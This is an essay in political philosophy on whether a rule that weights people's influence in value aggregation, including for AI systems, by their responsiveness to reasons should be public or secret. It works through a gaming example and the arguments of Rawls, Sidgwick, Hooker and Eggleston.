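# Public or secret weighting rules: legitimacy and gaming when influence depends on responsiveness to reasons

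## How could influence depend on responsiveness to reasons, and how could people game it?

Value aggregation combines many people's values or preferences into one collective result, such as a law, a budget or a set of instructions for an AI system. Every method of aggregation has a weighting rule, which sets how much each person's values or preferences count. In most elections the rule is one person, one vote. A different rule would give more weight to people who are more responsive to reasons, meaning more disposed to recognise good reasons and to change their judgment or conduct because of them. People would then gain influence by appearing more responsive than they are. Publishing the rule lets the people it governs understand and contest it, but also shows them what to imitate. Keeping it secret makes imitation harder, but leaves people under a rule they cannot examine. Few authors have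 addressed this choice directly, so most of the arguments and evidence come from related work in political philosophy, economics, computer science and law.

### Weights in value aggregation

AI developers already aggregate values, often without describing it that way. They train language models partly on the judgments of human annotators, who compare two responses and pick the better one, and they fit a single scoring function to all those picks. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that when annotators disagree about what is desirable, fitting a single function settles the disagreement. They show that under idealised conditions the standard method ranks responses by the Borda count, a voting rule that places a response higher the more likely a randomly drawn person is to prefer it to a randomly drawn alternative. The method treats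 annotators as interchangeable, so careless judges count as much as careful ones.

Giving everyone equal weight is itself a normative choice. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) lists equal weighting, weighting by population and aggregation through deliberation among the options, and observes that each encodes different normative priorities. Baum (2020) divides the design of a system that combines people's views into three decisions: whose views to include, how to identify those views, and how to combine them. Weighting by responsiveness to reasons is part of the third decision, but unlike an ordinary vote, it requires someone to assess each person as well as record their view.

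The best-known proposal for aggregating improved versions of people's values is coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), which the AI theorist Yudkowsky put forward in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) as a goal for a very powerful AI. The AI would do what people would agree in wanting if they knew more and reasoned better. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it holds a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so in the relevant sense Fred wants box B. CEV would improve everyone's reasoning in a model, whereas a responsiveness rule would rank people by the reasoning they show now. A later account, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, gives every living person equal weight, with a fallback that drops the parts of people's extrapolated decision-making that would, given unchecked power, ignore everyone else. Yet Yudkowsky suggests that a strong,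 unmuddled preference of 10% of humanity might override a weak, muddled preference of 60%, and that agreement counts for more when people back it with "more settled philosophy". Yudkowsky treats these details as provisional, but they let the quality of a person's thinking affect that person's influence.

A reader's comment under the Arbital entry lists several starting points for assigning influence. Equal weight could go to everyone alive, to everyone who has ever lived, or to any creature whose wishes could be extrapolated, or weight could be proportional to present power. The commenter doubts that any of these is natural enough to stop people arguing for the others. Weighting people by their responsiveness to reasons is another possible starting point.

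### What responsiveness to reasons is

The most developed account of responsiveness to reasons comes from the theory of moral responsibility. Fischer and Ravizza, in *Moral Responsibility for Actions* (2012), a chapter of a book first published in 1998, ask what kind of control people must have over their actions to be fairly held responsible for them. Part of their answer is that the action must come from a process that responds to reasons, which they call a mechanism. They divide this responsiveness into receptivity, the capacity to recognise reasons, and reactivity, the capacity to turn recognised reasons into choices and then into behaviour.

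Todd and Tognazzini (2008), in *A Problem for Guidance Control*, illustrate the first capacity, receptivity, with someone who buys a concert ticket for $50. If the buyer would have seen a price of $5 million as a sufficient reason not to buy, the buyer is receptive to at least that reason. But if the same buyer would not have seen a price of $6 million as a reason to refrain, the recognition looks like an accident. Fischer and Ravizza therefore require receptivity to form an understandable pattern across many possible situations. They require much less for reactivity, only one possible situation in which the person sees a sufficient reason to act differently and does so because of it.

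On this account, responsiveness is a disposition. It concerns what a person would do in situations that mostly never arise, so a test can only sample those situations. The account also sets a threshold, which most adults presumably pass, but weighting people's influence requires degrees of responsiveness. Coates and Swenson (2012) propose such degrees in *Reasons-responsiveness and degrees of responsibility*. They compare two friends who each break a promise to collect you from the airport. Marcia is depressed and struggles to leave the couch, while Thomas would rather watch a film. Both would have gone out for a million dollars or to escape a fire, so both pass the threshold. Coates and Swenson measure the difference between them by how much the actual circumstances would have to change before each acted on a sufficient reason. They make the degree of receptivity depend on how intelligible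 the person's pattern of recognizing reasons is.

All these philosophers want to know who deserves blame, and how much. None of them proposes allocating political influence by responsiveness to reasons, so a weighting rule built on their work puts it to a new use.

### Why anyone would weight people this way

The case for unequal weights depends on the purpose of the aggregation. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) separates preferences about one's own welfare from all-things-considered judgments, which include moral and legal considerations. Equal weights seem right if the goal is total welfare, since a person's pain matters no less if they argue badly. They seem less apt for judgments about what ought to happen, because people making those judgments are trying to get something right, and some may be better at it than others.

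*Endogenous Epistemic Weighting under Heterogeneous Information* (2026) formalizes this idea. Each voter *i* has a weight *w<sub>i</sub>*, and a proposal passes when its supporters hold at least half of the total weight. Ordinary majority rule is the special case in which all weights are equal, so it makes no use of the fact that some voters are better informed. This reasoning applies most naturally to questions that have a correct answer. It extends to values only if some value judgments are better supported by reasons than others and somebody can tell which. Anyone who denies either condition will see unequal weights as a loss of equality with no informational gain.

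One gentler way to use the same idea is to compare values instead of ranking people. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) counts one value as an improvement on another if many people would say that someone who switched to it from the other had learned something. Ranking people invites a charge of illiberalism. Knutzen (2020) addresses that charge in a related debate in *A Reason-First Approach to Personal Autonomy*, arguing that understanding autonomy as responsiveness to genuine reasons need not conflict with liberal commitments. A rule that takes influence away from low scorers would need a further defence, because a theory of autonomy does not itself take influence away from anyone.

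As far as the published literature shows, nobody runs a system that weights people by responsiveness to reasons, but researchers do have instruments for measuring deliberation. *Automatic generation of DRI Statements* (2025) describes several, including an index that rates how well participants justify their claims and respect one another, and another that rates how well they listen. These instruments assess discussions and don't affect how much anyone's vote counts.

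Community Notes, the programme through which users of the social network X attach corrections to posts, ties influence to a contributor's record of rating notes as helpful or unhelpful. According to *Auditing the Auditors* (2026), a contributor's Rating Impact score rises when their ratings match a note's final status and falls when they do not, and newcomers need a minimum score before they may write notes. The algorithm also removes raters whose ratings consistently fail to match the final status, as *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) explains. But agreement with the final status is a poor measure of responsiveness to reasons because, as *Auditing the Auditors* warns, contributors may simply side with the expected majority.

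### A simple score, and how Ben games it

A very plain score is enough to show the problem. Testers present a person with a set of arguments, some sound and some unsound, and note which ones move the person's judgment in the direction argued for. Then:

score = (share of sound arguments that move the person) − (share of unsound arguments that move the person)

The subtraction gives a score of zero to two kinds of unresponsive people: someone persuaded by every argument scores 1 − 1 = 0, and someone persuaded by none scores 0 − 0 = 0. A perfect score is 1, and the rule can treat negative scores as zero. The measure is crude because it doesn't separate receptivity from reactivity. It cannot distinguish a person who fails to see the force of an argument from one who sees it but refuses to change their mind. It also requires somebody to decide which arguments count as sound.

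Now take three people who must decide on a proposal, each tested on ten sound and ten unsound arguments.

| | Sound arguments that move them | Unsound arguments that move them | Score | View of the proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 8 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 0.6 | for |
| Ben | 5 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0.2 | against |
| Cem | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 0.2 | against |

With one vote each, the proposal fails by two to one. If each person's weight equals their score, Ana holds 0.6 of a total weight of 1.0, so the proposal passes.

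Suppose Ben finds out which test arguments are sound. He acts persuaded by those, holds firm against the others, and stops at a score of 0.6 to stay believable. The total weight is now 1.4, support falls to 0.6/1.4, or 43%, and the proposal fails, though neither Ben's opinion of it nor his ability to judge it has changed. Any score above 0.4 would have been enough to block Ana, and Ben would have reached 0.5 just by learning which three unsound arguments had fooled him.

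If Ana also learns the whole key and scores 1.0 while Ben stays at 0.6, her share returns to 56% and the proposal passes again. If all three learn it and score 1.0, the rule becomes one person, one vote, and the time they spent preparing is wasted. It is probably worse if only some people prepare, because influence then goes to those with the time, money or contacts to do so.

### Gaming and real improvement

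Gaming means raising one's measured score without improving the quality that the score is meant to measure. Ben's cramming is a clear case. If he instead spent the same weeks learning to spot weak inferences, and his score rose to 0.6 because he reasoned better, support would still fall to 43% and the proposal would still fail. But nobody would have cheated, and the result would have become more trustworthy by the rule's own standard. So neither a jump in someone's score nor a changed outcome is evidence of gaming on its own.

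On arguments they have not seen, the trained Ben would keep most of his gain, while the crammed Ben would drop back towards 0.2. Fischer and Ravizza's theory suggests why. Under that theory, responsiveness depends on how a person would respond to other reasons while the mechanism stays the same. The crammed Ben switches mechanisms, taking the test from memory but voting by his ordinary reasoning, so the test measures a process that plays no part in his vote. *Precis of My Way* (Fischer, 2010) describes a similar case, in which a person who responds to reasons only because of hypnosis or secret brain stimulation is not responsible, since the mechanism is not the person's own. The parallel is only partial, because Ben's trick is his own doing.

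People can also game the score without a leaked answer key. Because the score records changes of mind, someone can misstate their starting opinion and then "move" to the view they held all along. Or they can guess what the testers believe and drift towards it, much as a Community Notes rater might drift towards the expected majority. Some cases are hard to classify, because someone who memorises a list of common fallacies to pass may start noticing them elsewhere. Baum's *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* surveys other ways to tamper with a collective result.

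A score can mislead even when nobody games the test. Todd and Tognazzini imagine Tony, who sees that other people's pain is a reason not to slap them but cannot see this about one particular person. They also describe a version of Tony who is blind to a whole class of reasons, such as those based on pain, but sensitive to every other kind. Such a person could do well on a broad test and still miss the consideration that matters most in a particular vote. Keeping the weighting rule secret would not fix this measurement error.

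### Six things that can be public or hidden

Opacity means deliberately withholding some or all of a rule from the people it scores. It can be partial because a weighting rule has at least six parts that its operators can publish or withhold separately.

| Part | In the example | What people can contest if they know it | What it offers a gamer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | Give better reasoners more influence | Whether influence should depend on reasoning at all | Almost nothing |
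| Criterion | Sound arguments move the person and unsound ones do not | Whether this is a fair sign of good reasoning | The behaviour to imitate |
| Formula | One share minus the other, with weight equal to the score | Whether the penalty for gullibility is too heavy | Which behaviour pays best |
| Test content | The twenty arguments and the answer key | Whether an argument on the "unsound" list is in fact sound | The answers |
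| Timing and selection | When tests take place and whom the testers choose | Whether testers single out certain groups | When to be on one's best behaviour |
| Own score | Ben's 0.2 | A mistake in one's own result | Feedback on which tactics worked |

The third column gives the case for legitimacy, meaning the rule's standing with those it governs. The philosopher John Rawls required that the principles of basic institutions be public knowledge and that people knowingly accept them. Writers on AI make similar demands. *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* (2025) favours transparent aggregation because it lets people understand how a system weights their values. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) accepts that different groups may deserve different weights at different stages of building an AI system, but argues for setting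 those weights democratically, for instance through a deliberative council with expert advice. Citizens could hardly decide on weights without knowing at least the aim, the criterion and the formula.

The fourth column gives the case for robustness, meaning that scores keep tracking the quality after people start trying to raise them. The two cases conflict little over the aim, because knowing it helps a critic a great deal and a cheat very little. The picture is mixed for the criterion, since telling people that they should resist bad arguments may lead some of them to practise doing so. The conflict is greatest over the test content. Ben can show that the testers misclassified an argument only if he has seen the argument and its classification in the answer key, but once he has seen enough of them he can score 0.5 without reasoning any better. When the subject is values, the key can also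 put one side at a disadvantage. Suppose Ben's main ground for opposing the proposal is one of the ten arguments that the testers class as unsound. His vote then loses weight because he holds the view he would bring to it, and neither he nor Cem could find that out without access to the key.

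## What does the publicity condition require of a weighting rule?

Ben can complain about the answer key only if he has some right to know what is in it. The best-known ground for such a right is the publicity condition, Rawls's demand that principles be public and knowingly accepted. Rawls was writing about social justice as a whole, so applying the condition to weights extends it, and some parts fit weights better than others.

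### The condition in Rawls's own work

Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, imagines people choosing the principles of their society from behind a "veil of ignorance". They do not know their own class, talents or idea of a good life, so they cannot tailor the principles to suit themselves. Rawls also requires that any principle they choose name no particular person, apply to everyone, be public, rank conflicting claims, and not be overruled by any higher standard. He thinks these constraints are reasonable because the purpose of principles of justice is to settle the claims people make on their institutions and on one another. He does not derive them from the meaning of the word "right".

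Under the publicity constraint, the choosers assume that everyone will know as much about the principles as they would if they had agreed to them. General obedience is not enough, because everyone could understand and follow a principle without anyone openly recognising it as the shared one. Rawls wants the choosers to judge each candidate as an acknowledged charter for social life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) explains that the knowledge must also be mutual, so each person knows the rules and knows that the others know them. Ana, Ben and Cem would not meet the condition if each had worked out the weighting formula privately and believed that the other two did not know it.

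Publicity is also part of Rawls's argument for his own principles, which guarantee equal basic liberties and allow economic inequalities only when these benefit the worst off. Rawls argues that when people can see over a long period that their institutions satisfy such principles, they tend to develop a desire to act on them, so the arrangement generates its own support. He makes a related argument about self-respect, a person's sense that their plans are worth carrying out. Self-respect normally depends on the respect of others, and people show respect partly by being willing to explain their actions, "especially when the claims of others are overruled". When Ana overrules Ben and Cem because her weight is 0.6, somebody owes them an explanation that includes the weights.

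In *Political Liberalism* (2005, first published in 1993), Rawls divides publicity into three levels, each with a fairly natural counterpart for a weighting rule.

| Level | What citizens can know, for Rawls | Counterpart for a weighting rule |
|---|---|---|
| Principles | The principles of justice, and that basic institutions satisfy them | The rule, and evidence that its operators follow it |
| General beliefs | The facts about people and society that support the choice of principles | Evidence that the score measures good reasoning and that weighting by it improves decisions |
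| Full justification | The complete case for the principles | The complete case for giving better reasoners more influence |

Rawls requires only that the full justification be available in the public culture to anyone who wants it, and he does not expect many citizens to work through it. He draws the general beliefs from common sense and uncontroversial science, which is a demanding standard for a weighting rule. Nobody appears to have run such a system, so there is no settled evidence that it improves decisions. Operators who published the whole rule could therefore meet the publicity condition at the level of principles and still fall short at the level of general beliefs.

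### From publicity to weights

Rawls's materials yield an argument for public weights:

1. A person's weight fixes their share of the power that the group exercises over its members.
2. If people cannot easily leave the group, they should be able to knowingly accept the rule that fixes their shares, to contest it, and to correct mistakes in its use.
3. People cannot accept, contest or correct a share whose basis they do not know.
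4. So the basis of the weights should be public.

A weight fixes a share of power, but the share can differ a lot from the weight. Ben and Cem start with 0.2 each, a fifth of the total weight of 1.0, but they have no power because Ana's 0.6 is more than half of the total and she decides every question alone. When Ben crams and raises his score to 0.6, the total rises to 1.4. Nobody now holds half of it, and any two of the three can outvote the third. Cem, still on 0.2, now has as much power as Ana. He could not work this out from his own score and the formula alone. He also needs the other scores, though they can be listed without names.

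The argument's moral force comes mostly from its second premise. Rawls's view of why political power is special supports this premise. He thought that people do not enter or leave political society voluntarily, that the state backs its decisions with force, and that in a constitutional regime political power belongs to the citizens as a collective body. If citizens own that power jointly, it is hard to defend dividing it in a way that some of them cannot inspect.

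The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives three further arguments for public rules. First, people who do not know what constrains them cannot freely identify with those constraints, so secrecy damages their political autonomy. Second, citizens who maintain just institutions together enjoy a kind of civic friendship, much as the members of an orchestra share in a performance, and they lose it when they cannot tell what the others are contributing. Third, people are more likely to support institutions they can see are just.

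The autonomy argument seems the best of these for present purposes. The argument from support relies on a psychological assumption, and publicity could instead reduce support if people saw the weights clearly and disliked them. But Joseph Raz and Steven Wall have questioned whether the interest in political autonomy is important enough to justify Rawls's related doctrine of public reason, which requires people to defend political decisions with reasons that all citizens could be expected to endorse. Someone who shares their doubt and thinks good decisions matter more than knowing acceptance will reject the second premise, and further appeals to Rawls are unlikely to persuade them.

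The premise is also weaker where people can leave. Rawls held that principles of justice constrain associations such as churches without governing their internal life. A contributor who dislikes the Community Notes ratings can stop contributing, so under this argument that contributor has a weaker claim than a citizen whose vote on taxes had lost half its weight. A rule for combining people's values in an AI system would be a harder case, because users might be able to switch to another system, but decisions made on the system's advice could still affect people who never chose it.

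### Christiano and visible equality

A legal maxim holds that justice must be seen to be done. According to Kogelmann's *Seeing Justice Done* (2021), Rawls and the democratic theorist Thomas Christiano defend a similar demand for social justice. They hold that a distribution must be just and that people must also see that it is just.

Christiano's version says institutions should treat people as equals in a way those people can see for themselves. People disagree about justice, and each tends to see it from their own point of view, so an official's assurance of equal treatment does little to reassure anyone who suspects the official of the same bias. Equal votes solve this problem easily, since anybody can check that each person has one and can follow the count.

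A defender of weights could reply that everyone takes the same test under the same formula, so the rule does treat people as equals. But Ben can see this only if he can see that the test is even-handed, and he and the testers may disagree about the arguments it contains. Publishing the test would let him state his objection but wouldn't settle it. Christiano's view is therefore more demanding than the four-step argument. It counts against secret weights and probably against public ones too, unless people who disagree about politics can still agree on who reasons well.

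### How far down the six layers?

The publicity condition clearly covers the aim, the criterion and the formula, because participants in an institution have to know what its rules require. Rawls adds that each person must be able to understand principles of justice and use them in deliberation, which limits how complicated they can be. A formula that subtracts one share from another easily meets this requirement. A formula fitted by computer to thousands of features of people's speech might not, even if the operators published all of it, because hardly anyone could use it to work out why they had the weight they did.

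A further difficulty for the criterion is that a public rule must, on the account in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, give clear directions, rest on information that citizens can obtain, and let others verify whether people comply. Rawls used this requirement to argue that a just society should distribute rights, income and opportunities rather than welfare, which nobody can measure accurately. G. A. Cohen argued that justice requires people to consider the worst off when they choose a job. Andrew Williams objected, on similar grounds, that others could seldom tell whether a particular choice met this standard.

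Responsiveness to reasons seems at least as hard to observe as welfare, since a test can only sample it. A designer would use the twenty-argument score because it is observable. But then the rule that the public can check is one that weights people by how they react to those twenty arguments. Its operators may describe it as weighting by responsiveness only if the public can also check how closely the score tracks responsiveness.

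Whether the publicity condition covers test content depends on how the choice of questions is classified. Suppose first that it is part of administering the rule. Rawls's condition governs principles for basic institutions, and officials who apply a public principle need not announce every step. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example in discussing Kant's publicity test, an older, related condition. If a government announced the date of a raid on the local mafia, the targets would escape, but the need to hide the date does not make the raid unjust. The government can still publish its general policy on raids. The entry treats some refusals to release documents in the same way, provided that the public can debate the permitted grounds for refusal and that there are procedural checks. Testers could likewise keep the twenty arguments secret under a published policy stating who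 picks them, why they are secret and who checks the choice.

Now suppose that the answer key is part of the rule. "Sound arguments should move you" gives Ben very little to accept or reject until somebody decides which arguments are sound. A tax law that told people to pay a fair share but kept the rates secret would have the same problem. If the key gives the criterion its content, the publicity condition applies to the key too. The operators must then either publish the key and put up with cramming, or hide it and stop claiming that people have knowingly accepted the rule.

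Neither answer seems right for every argument on the list. Rawls's standard for general beliefs suggests a way to sort them, though he never used it for this purpose. An argument that confuses "all" with "some", or adds up its figures wrongly, is unsound by standards that nearly everyone shares. In those cases the key adds nothing controversial to the public criterion, and testers can reasonably treat the item as administration. But calling an argument about how much liberty to give up for security unsound takes a side, so the testers should either leave it out or publish it with their reasons. However, a test of only logic and arithmetic would miss Tony, who reasons well in general but cannot see one kind of moral reason. The items that are easiest to justify hiding would therefore reveal the least about how people reason about values.

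Rawls also offers some support for keeping the key hidden. In discussing how principles should rank claims, he excludes trial by combat because people adopt principles of justice to avoid "the appeal to force and cunning". If publishing the key gives extra weight to whoever crams best, cunning again affects the result. Rawls was objecting to a principle that openly rewards force or cunning, and a rule that people manage to cheat is a lesser failing. Still, a designer who cares about Rawls's reasons for wanting public principles has some reason to care about gaming too.

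Secrecy about when tests occur is easier to justify than secrecy about their content. People can know that tests occur without knowing the dates, and the argument for keeping the dates secret resembles the one for the raid. The selection of people for testing needs more openness, because testers could target particular groups. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that verification need only work in the aggregate. We can find out roughly how much people litter without knowing who dropped what. Similarly, figures on how often testers select each group would allow an aggregate check without disclosing the next date.

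Ben has to see his own score, or he cannot correct a mistake in it. The argument doesn't justify showing it to his neighbours. They need to know how the scores are distributed and that the operators apply the formula honestly, and they can learn both without learning that Ben got 0.2.

### Kogelmann's objections

The most sustained criticism of Rawlsian publicity is in philosopher Brian Kogelmann's book *Secret Government*. Kogelmann grants that there are compelling arguments for making justice visible. But *Seeing Justice Done* argues that "seeing" justice could mean many things, and that every version requires people to give up something else they value.

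Weights illustrate the difficulty. If citizens must be able to check each person's weight, everyone's score becomes public. A simple, observable measure would protect more privacy but would probably measure reasoning worse. Citizens could instead rely on inspectors who see everything, but then they would be trusting the inspectors and checking little themselves. The best reply is that these problems depend on what is published. The justice of a whole economy depends on millions of transactions, whereas a weighting rule is a short document and a list of numbers. Publishing the aim, criterion and formula reveals little private information, and most of the trade-offs Kogelmann describes would arise over test content and individual scores. So his objection is stronger against a demand to publish everything than against a demand to publish the rule.

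Kogelmann also defends closed deliberation, which does not require closed rules. In an essay for the Independent Institute, Jimmy Alfonso Licon summarises the reasoning: voters dislike politicians who change their positions, so legislators find it easier to compromise and admit mistakes when nobody is watching. Ben might be similarly reluctant to give way to a good argument in front of his neighbours. That is a reason to keep his answers confidential but not to hide the formula, because legislators in a closed session still know the rules of their assembly, and the public still sees the law they pass.

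In *Mutual Knowledge of Justice* (2021), another chapter of the book, Kogelmann discusses Rawls's idea that citizens should all accept the same theory of justice and know that everyone else accepts it. He thinks the main reason to want this is social unity. But he considers this knowledge very hard to produce in a diverse society, and he calls the mechanisms he proposes "deeply imperfect".

A responsiveness rule would make this worse. If officials make a good case for the rule and then ask people whether they accept it, anyone who suspects that yielding to good cases raises their score has a reason to say yes. Their saying yes is therefore weak evidence that they agree. A secret ballot on the rule, with one equal vote each, would remove most of that pressure. The argument for public weights also requires less than Rawls wanted. Ben can contest the formula if he knows it and knows that others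 know it, even if he doesn't know how many of them approve. He loses the assurance that his fellow citizens live under the rule willingly, which matters a good deal to anyone who values civic friendship and less to someone moved mainly by autonomy.

Kogelmann's remaining target is full publicity, which he describes in *Putting the Philosopher in the Model* (2021) as the demand that people in Rawls's just society have access, in some sense, to everything the philosopher says in working out the theory. He finds many interpretations of this demand and deep trade-offs between them, though he also thinks that insisting on it would serve worthwhile ends. The main reply is to read the demand modestly, since Rawls asked only that the full justification be available. Operators could meet this modest version by publishing their reasons, their evidence that the score works and the best objections they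 know of.

Even requiring people who judge arguments to explain their decisions publicly may ask too much of them. Licon's essay for the Independent Institute draws on the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, who argues that experts rely on trained intuitions they often cannot put into words. If they may act only on reasons they can explain to the public, they lose some of their skill or start inventing reasons. A good judge of arguments might well sense that an argument fails before being able to say why. But this is a weak excuse for leaving weights unexplained. A doctor with an unexplained hunch can order another test to see whether it was right, but no comparable check would show that a contested argument about values belonged on the "unsound" list. When a judge's hunch takes away part of somebody's vote, asking for the reason seems fair, and an item that nobody can explain should probably be removed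 from the test.

### Would a public ranking damage self-respect?

Publishing the rule could hurt the people who do badly under it. Rawls considers a similar harm in his case against utilitarianism, which he treats as the principle of maximising average well-being. That principle can require the less fortunate to accept worse lives for the sake of a higher average. Once everybody knows this, he argues, the least advantaged will find it harder to be confident of their own worth. Rawls does not let utilitarians avoid this damage by encouraging people to believe in some other principle, because the people choosing principles must assess each one as public. Any loss of self-esteem that follows from a principle's being public therefore counts against the principle itself.

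The same reasoning applies to weights. On Rawls's terms, if a public ranking humiliates Ben, its operators cannot spare his feelings by making it secret. They would have to change it or give it up.

We would need data to know how bad the harm would be, and Rawls offers only general psychology. There are reasons to expect it to be worse than the harm of a low income. Ben can blame a low income on bad luck or an unfair economy, but a low score is an official judgment on the faculty he uses to decide what is worth wanting. Rawls later stressed that people form their idea of themselves as citizens partly from the public culture they grow up in, and children under this rule would learn that Ana's judgment counts three times as much as Ben's. Rawls also wrote that when a political order asks too much of people, some become resentful and ready to protest, perhaps violently, while others withdraw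 into private life and become cynical about public principles. Withdrawal would be a particular problem here, because a rule meant to reward engagement with reasons would be driving some people away from public argument.

A defender of weights can borrow a reply from Rawls. His principles treat natural abilities as in some respects a common asset, so talented people may gain from their talents only in ways that also help those with less talent. Perhaps Ana's extra influence is acceptable if it leads to laws that are better for Ben. Rawls could not use this reply himself, because he allows such inequalities only within a framework of equal basic liberties, which for him include political liberties. But someone who thinks political influence is a tool for producing good decisions still can.

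Operators might reduce the harm by keeping individual scores confidential, giving everyone a substantial minimum weight, or letting people retake the test. Rawls would probably have seen a drawback in retesting, because he wanted some questions, including which groups may vote, settled once and for all. He thought that leaving them open raises the stakes of politics and makes people insecure. Regular retests would give Ben another chance but would also keep his standing permanently in doubt.

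In *A proeminência moral da publicidade dos Princípios da Justiça*, De Lima (2010) reads Rawls as holding that reciprocity and self-respect are already implicit in the public recognition of shared principles. On that reading, citizens show one another respect partly by living under terms that all of them can see. A secret ranking would therefore deny them a form of respect, though it might well hurt fewer feelings while it stayed secret. Ben would lack that respect even if he never found out that his vote counts for a third of Ana's.

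## Can a secret rule be morally justified?

Rawls's case for public weights won't persuade someone who values a weighting rule only for the decisions it produces. If hiding the rule leads to better decisions, that person will ask what is wrong with hiding it. The most developed defence of secrecy comes from utilitarianism, which holds that an act is right if it creates at least as much happiness overall as any alternative.

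### Sidgwick and Government House

The philosopher Henry Sidgwick argued in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874) that some acts may be right only if they stay secret. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with his examples of celibacy and lying. Either would be terrible if everyone did it, but a few people can do it without harm. Society can openly admit that celibacy is permissible, because most people want to marry anyway. If it openly admitted that useful lies are permissible, people would become less reluctant to lie, and lying would spread. So a utilitarian may sometimes have to tell a useful lie while publicly upholding the ban on lying. Sidgwick also thought the opinion that secrecy can make an act right "should itself be kept comparatively secret".

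A gameable weighting rule resembles lying more than celibacy, because public knowledge of it changes the behaviour that made it useful. Sidgwick would hide utilitarian reasoning from ordinary people because he thought they might lack the time to apply it, misunderstand it, or distrust a doctrine with so many exceptions. The operators of a weighting rule fear instead that people, especially clever ones, will study the rule and learn to game it.

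The philosopher Bernard Williams called Sidgwick's position "Government House utilitarianism", after the residence of a colonial governor. The objection is that an enlightened few would rule everyone else by principles kept secret from them. A secret responsiveness rule is open to the same objection, since it would build Sidgwick's division between the enlightened and the rest into a voting system.

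De Lazari-Radek and Singer (2013), in *Konsekwencjalizm i tajemnica*, the Polish version of an article first published in English in 2010, defend Sidgwick. They argue that any coherent consequentialism, meaning any view that judges acts by their outcomes, must accept some "esoteric morality", or moral principles that some people ought not to know. They offer a case for each part of Sidgwick's claim:

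- A consequentialist publicly asks people to give 10% of their income to the poor, because a higher demand would make them cynical and raise less money. In private, the same person gives far more and advises a committed friend to do so too.
- An officer teaches a select group how to break terrorists psychologically in extreme cases, and teaches everyone else to treat prisoners humanely.
- A general quietly spares a deserter from mandatory life imprisonment because the man has two small children, then has the records destroyed.
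- A surgeon secretly kills one patient whose organs will save four others. De Lazari-Radek and Singer accept that this is right if perfect secrecy is certain, but they think nobody should recommend it even in private, because real doctors never have that certainty.

The deserter's case is the closest to a weighting rule. If soldiers knew that fathers of young children could desert without punishment, more of them would desert, so keeping the exception secret stops people from exploiting it. However, the general's secret spares a man punishment, while a secret weighting rule takes influence away from Ben to improve decisions.

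The general also makes a single decision that one or two trusted people know about, whereas a weighting rule needs testers, programmers and clerks, and operates at every vote. De Lazari-Radek and Singer concede that the more often a surgeon killed patients, the more likely the public would be to find out. Repeated use would also make a secret weighting rule more likely to be exposed. If each vote carried a 1% chance of exposing the rule, it would have about a 37% chance of staying secret through 100 votes. A consequentialist therefore has to treat the loss of trust after exposure as a likely consequence.

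De Lazari-Radek and Singer themselves think consequentialists should avoid esoteric morality in most cases, because trust helps societies prosper and elites are good at convincing themselves that their privileges are justified. Their example is colonial administrators who discuss policy with one another and with the imperial government but never with the people it affects, and so miss criticism that would have exposed their mistakes. Many people also do not want to be deceived. If well-being consists in getting what one wants, deception makes their lives worse even if they never discover it.

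One of their reasons applies especially to a responsiveness rule. People deceived about the reasons for a policy cannot develop the habit of thinking critically about those reasons. A secret responsiveness rule would therefore give influence to people who weigh reasons well while preventing them from weighing the reasons for the rule itself. Secrecy might still produce better decisions overall, but a consequentialist must show that its gains are large and lasting before recommending it, and whether they are is an empirical question.

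### Hooker's reply

Brad Hooker is also a consequentialist, but he thinks an act is right if it follows the moral code whose general acceptance would have the best results. In his book *Ideal Code, Real World*, he rejected Sidgwick's secrecy as paternalistic and duplicitous, and wrong even where it would do the most good. He imagined a million people who can follow only very simple rules, and one genius who could do more good by following complicated ones. Hooker thought the genius should follow the simple rules unless that would lead to disaster.

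De Lazari-Radek and Singer attack that exception. In their story, the simple soldiers obey a rule to hold their positions until ordered to retreat. The genius sees that a position is hopeless, flees, and meets a television crew that asks why he left. If he answers honestly, other soldiers will decide for themselves when to run, and the country will lose its defence. He has to lie about his reasons to prevent that disaster, so Hooker's exception seems to permit esoteric morality.

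In his reply, *Publicity in morality* (2010), Hooker defends the idea that moral rules must be suitable for teaching, for guiding behaviour and for justifying one's behaviour to others. He also points out that if every act is judged by its consequences, including acts of blaming and punishing, then oddly an act could be right even though other people ought to blame and punish whoever did it. De Lazari-Radek and Singer accept that people should make decisions by rules and that rules should form public morality. Hooker goes further in *Wrongness, Evolutionary Debunking, Public Rules* (2016), arguing that if nobody should be blamed for following the best public rules, there are strong reasons to let those rules settle what is right and wrong.

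The story of the genius shows that a rule-consequentialist with a disaster exception cannot rule out every secret. But the exception would seldom justify a secret weighting rule. If the operators can't make weights work in public, they can go back to one person, one vote. That might lead to somewhat worse decisions, but it would rarely be a disaster.

Hooker's requirement also gives designers a practical test, whether a society could teach and openly defend the permission to keep a particular secret. A rule that examiners may hide the questions until the exam passes easily, and children learn it at school. It is hard to imagine a teacher defending a rule that officials may count your vote for less on grounds you may never learn.

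### Eggleston against the publicity condition

A supporter of secrecy could instead deny that publicity is a fair demand to make. Eggleston (2013), in *Rejecting the Publicity Condition*, distinguishes three versions of the demand, from weakest to strongest:

1. **The ban on self-effacing theories.** A moral theory is unacceptable if circumstances could arise in which it required everyone it applies to not to subscribe to it.
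2. **The ban on esoteric theories.** A moral theory is unacceptable if circumstances could arise in which it required even one person it applies to not to subscribe to it.
3. **Rawls's condition.** Everyone must be able to accept the theory and publicly acknowledge it to one another.

Eggleston discusses moral theories, but weighting rules can fail in similar ways. A rule that works only while Ben doesn't know it is esoteric. A rule that works only if nobody, including its operators, knows it is self-effacing. A scoring program that no human can interpret would come close to this. If everyone privately knew the rule but it stopped working once people discussed it openly, it would violate only Rawls's condition.

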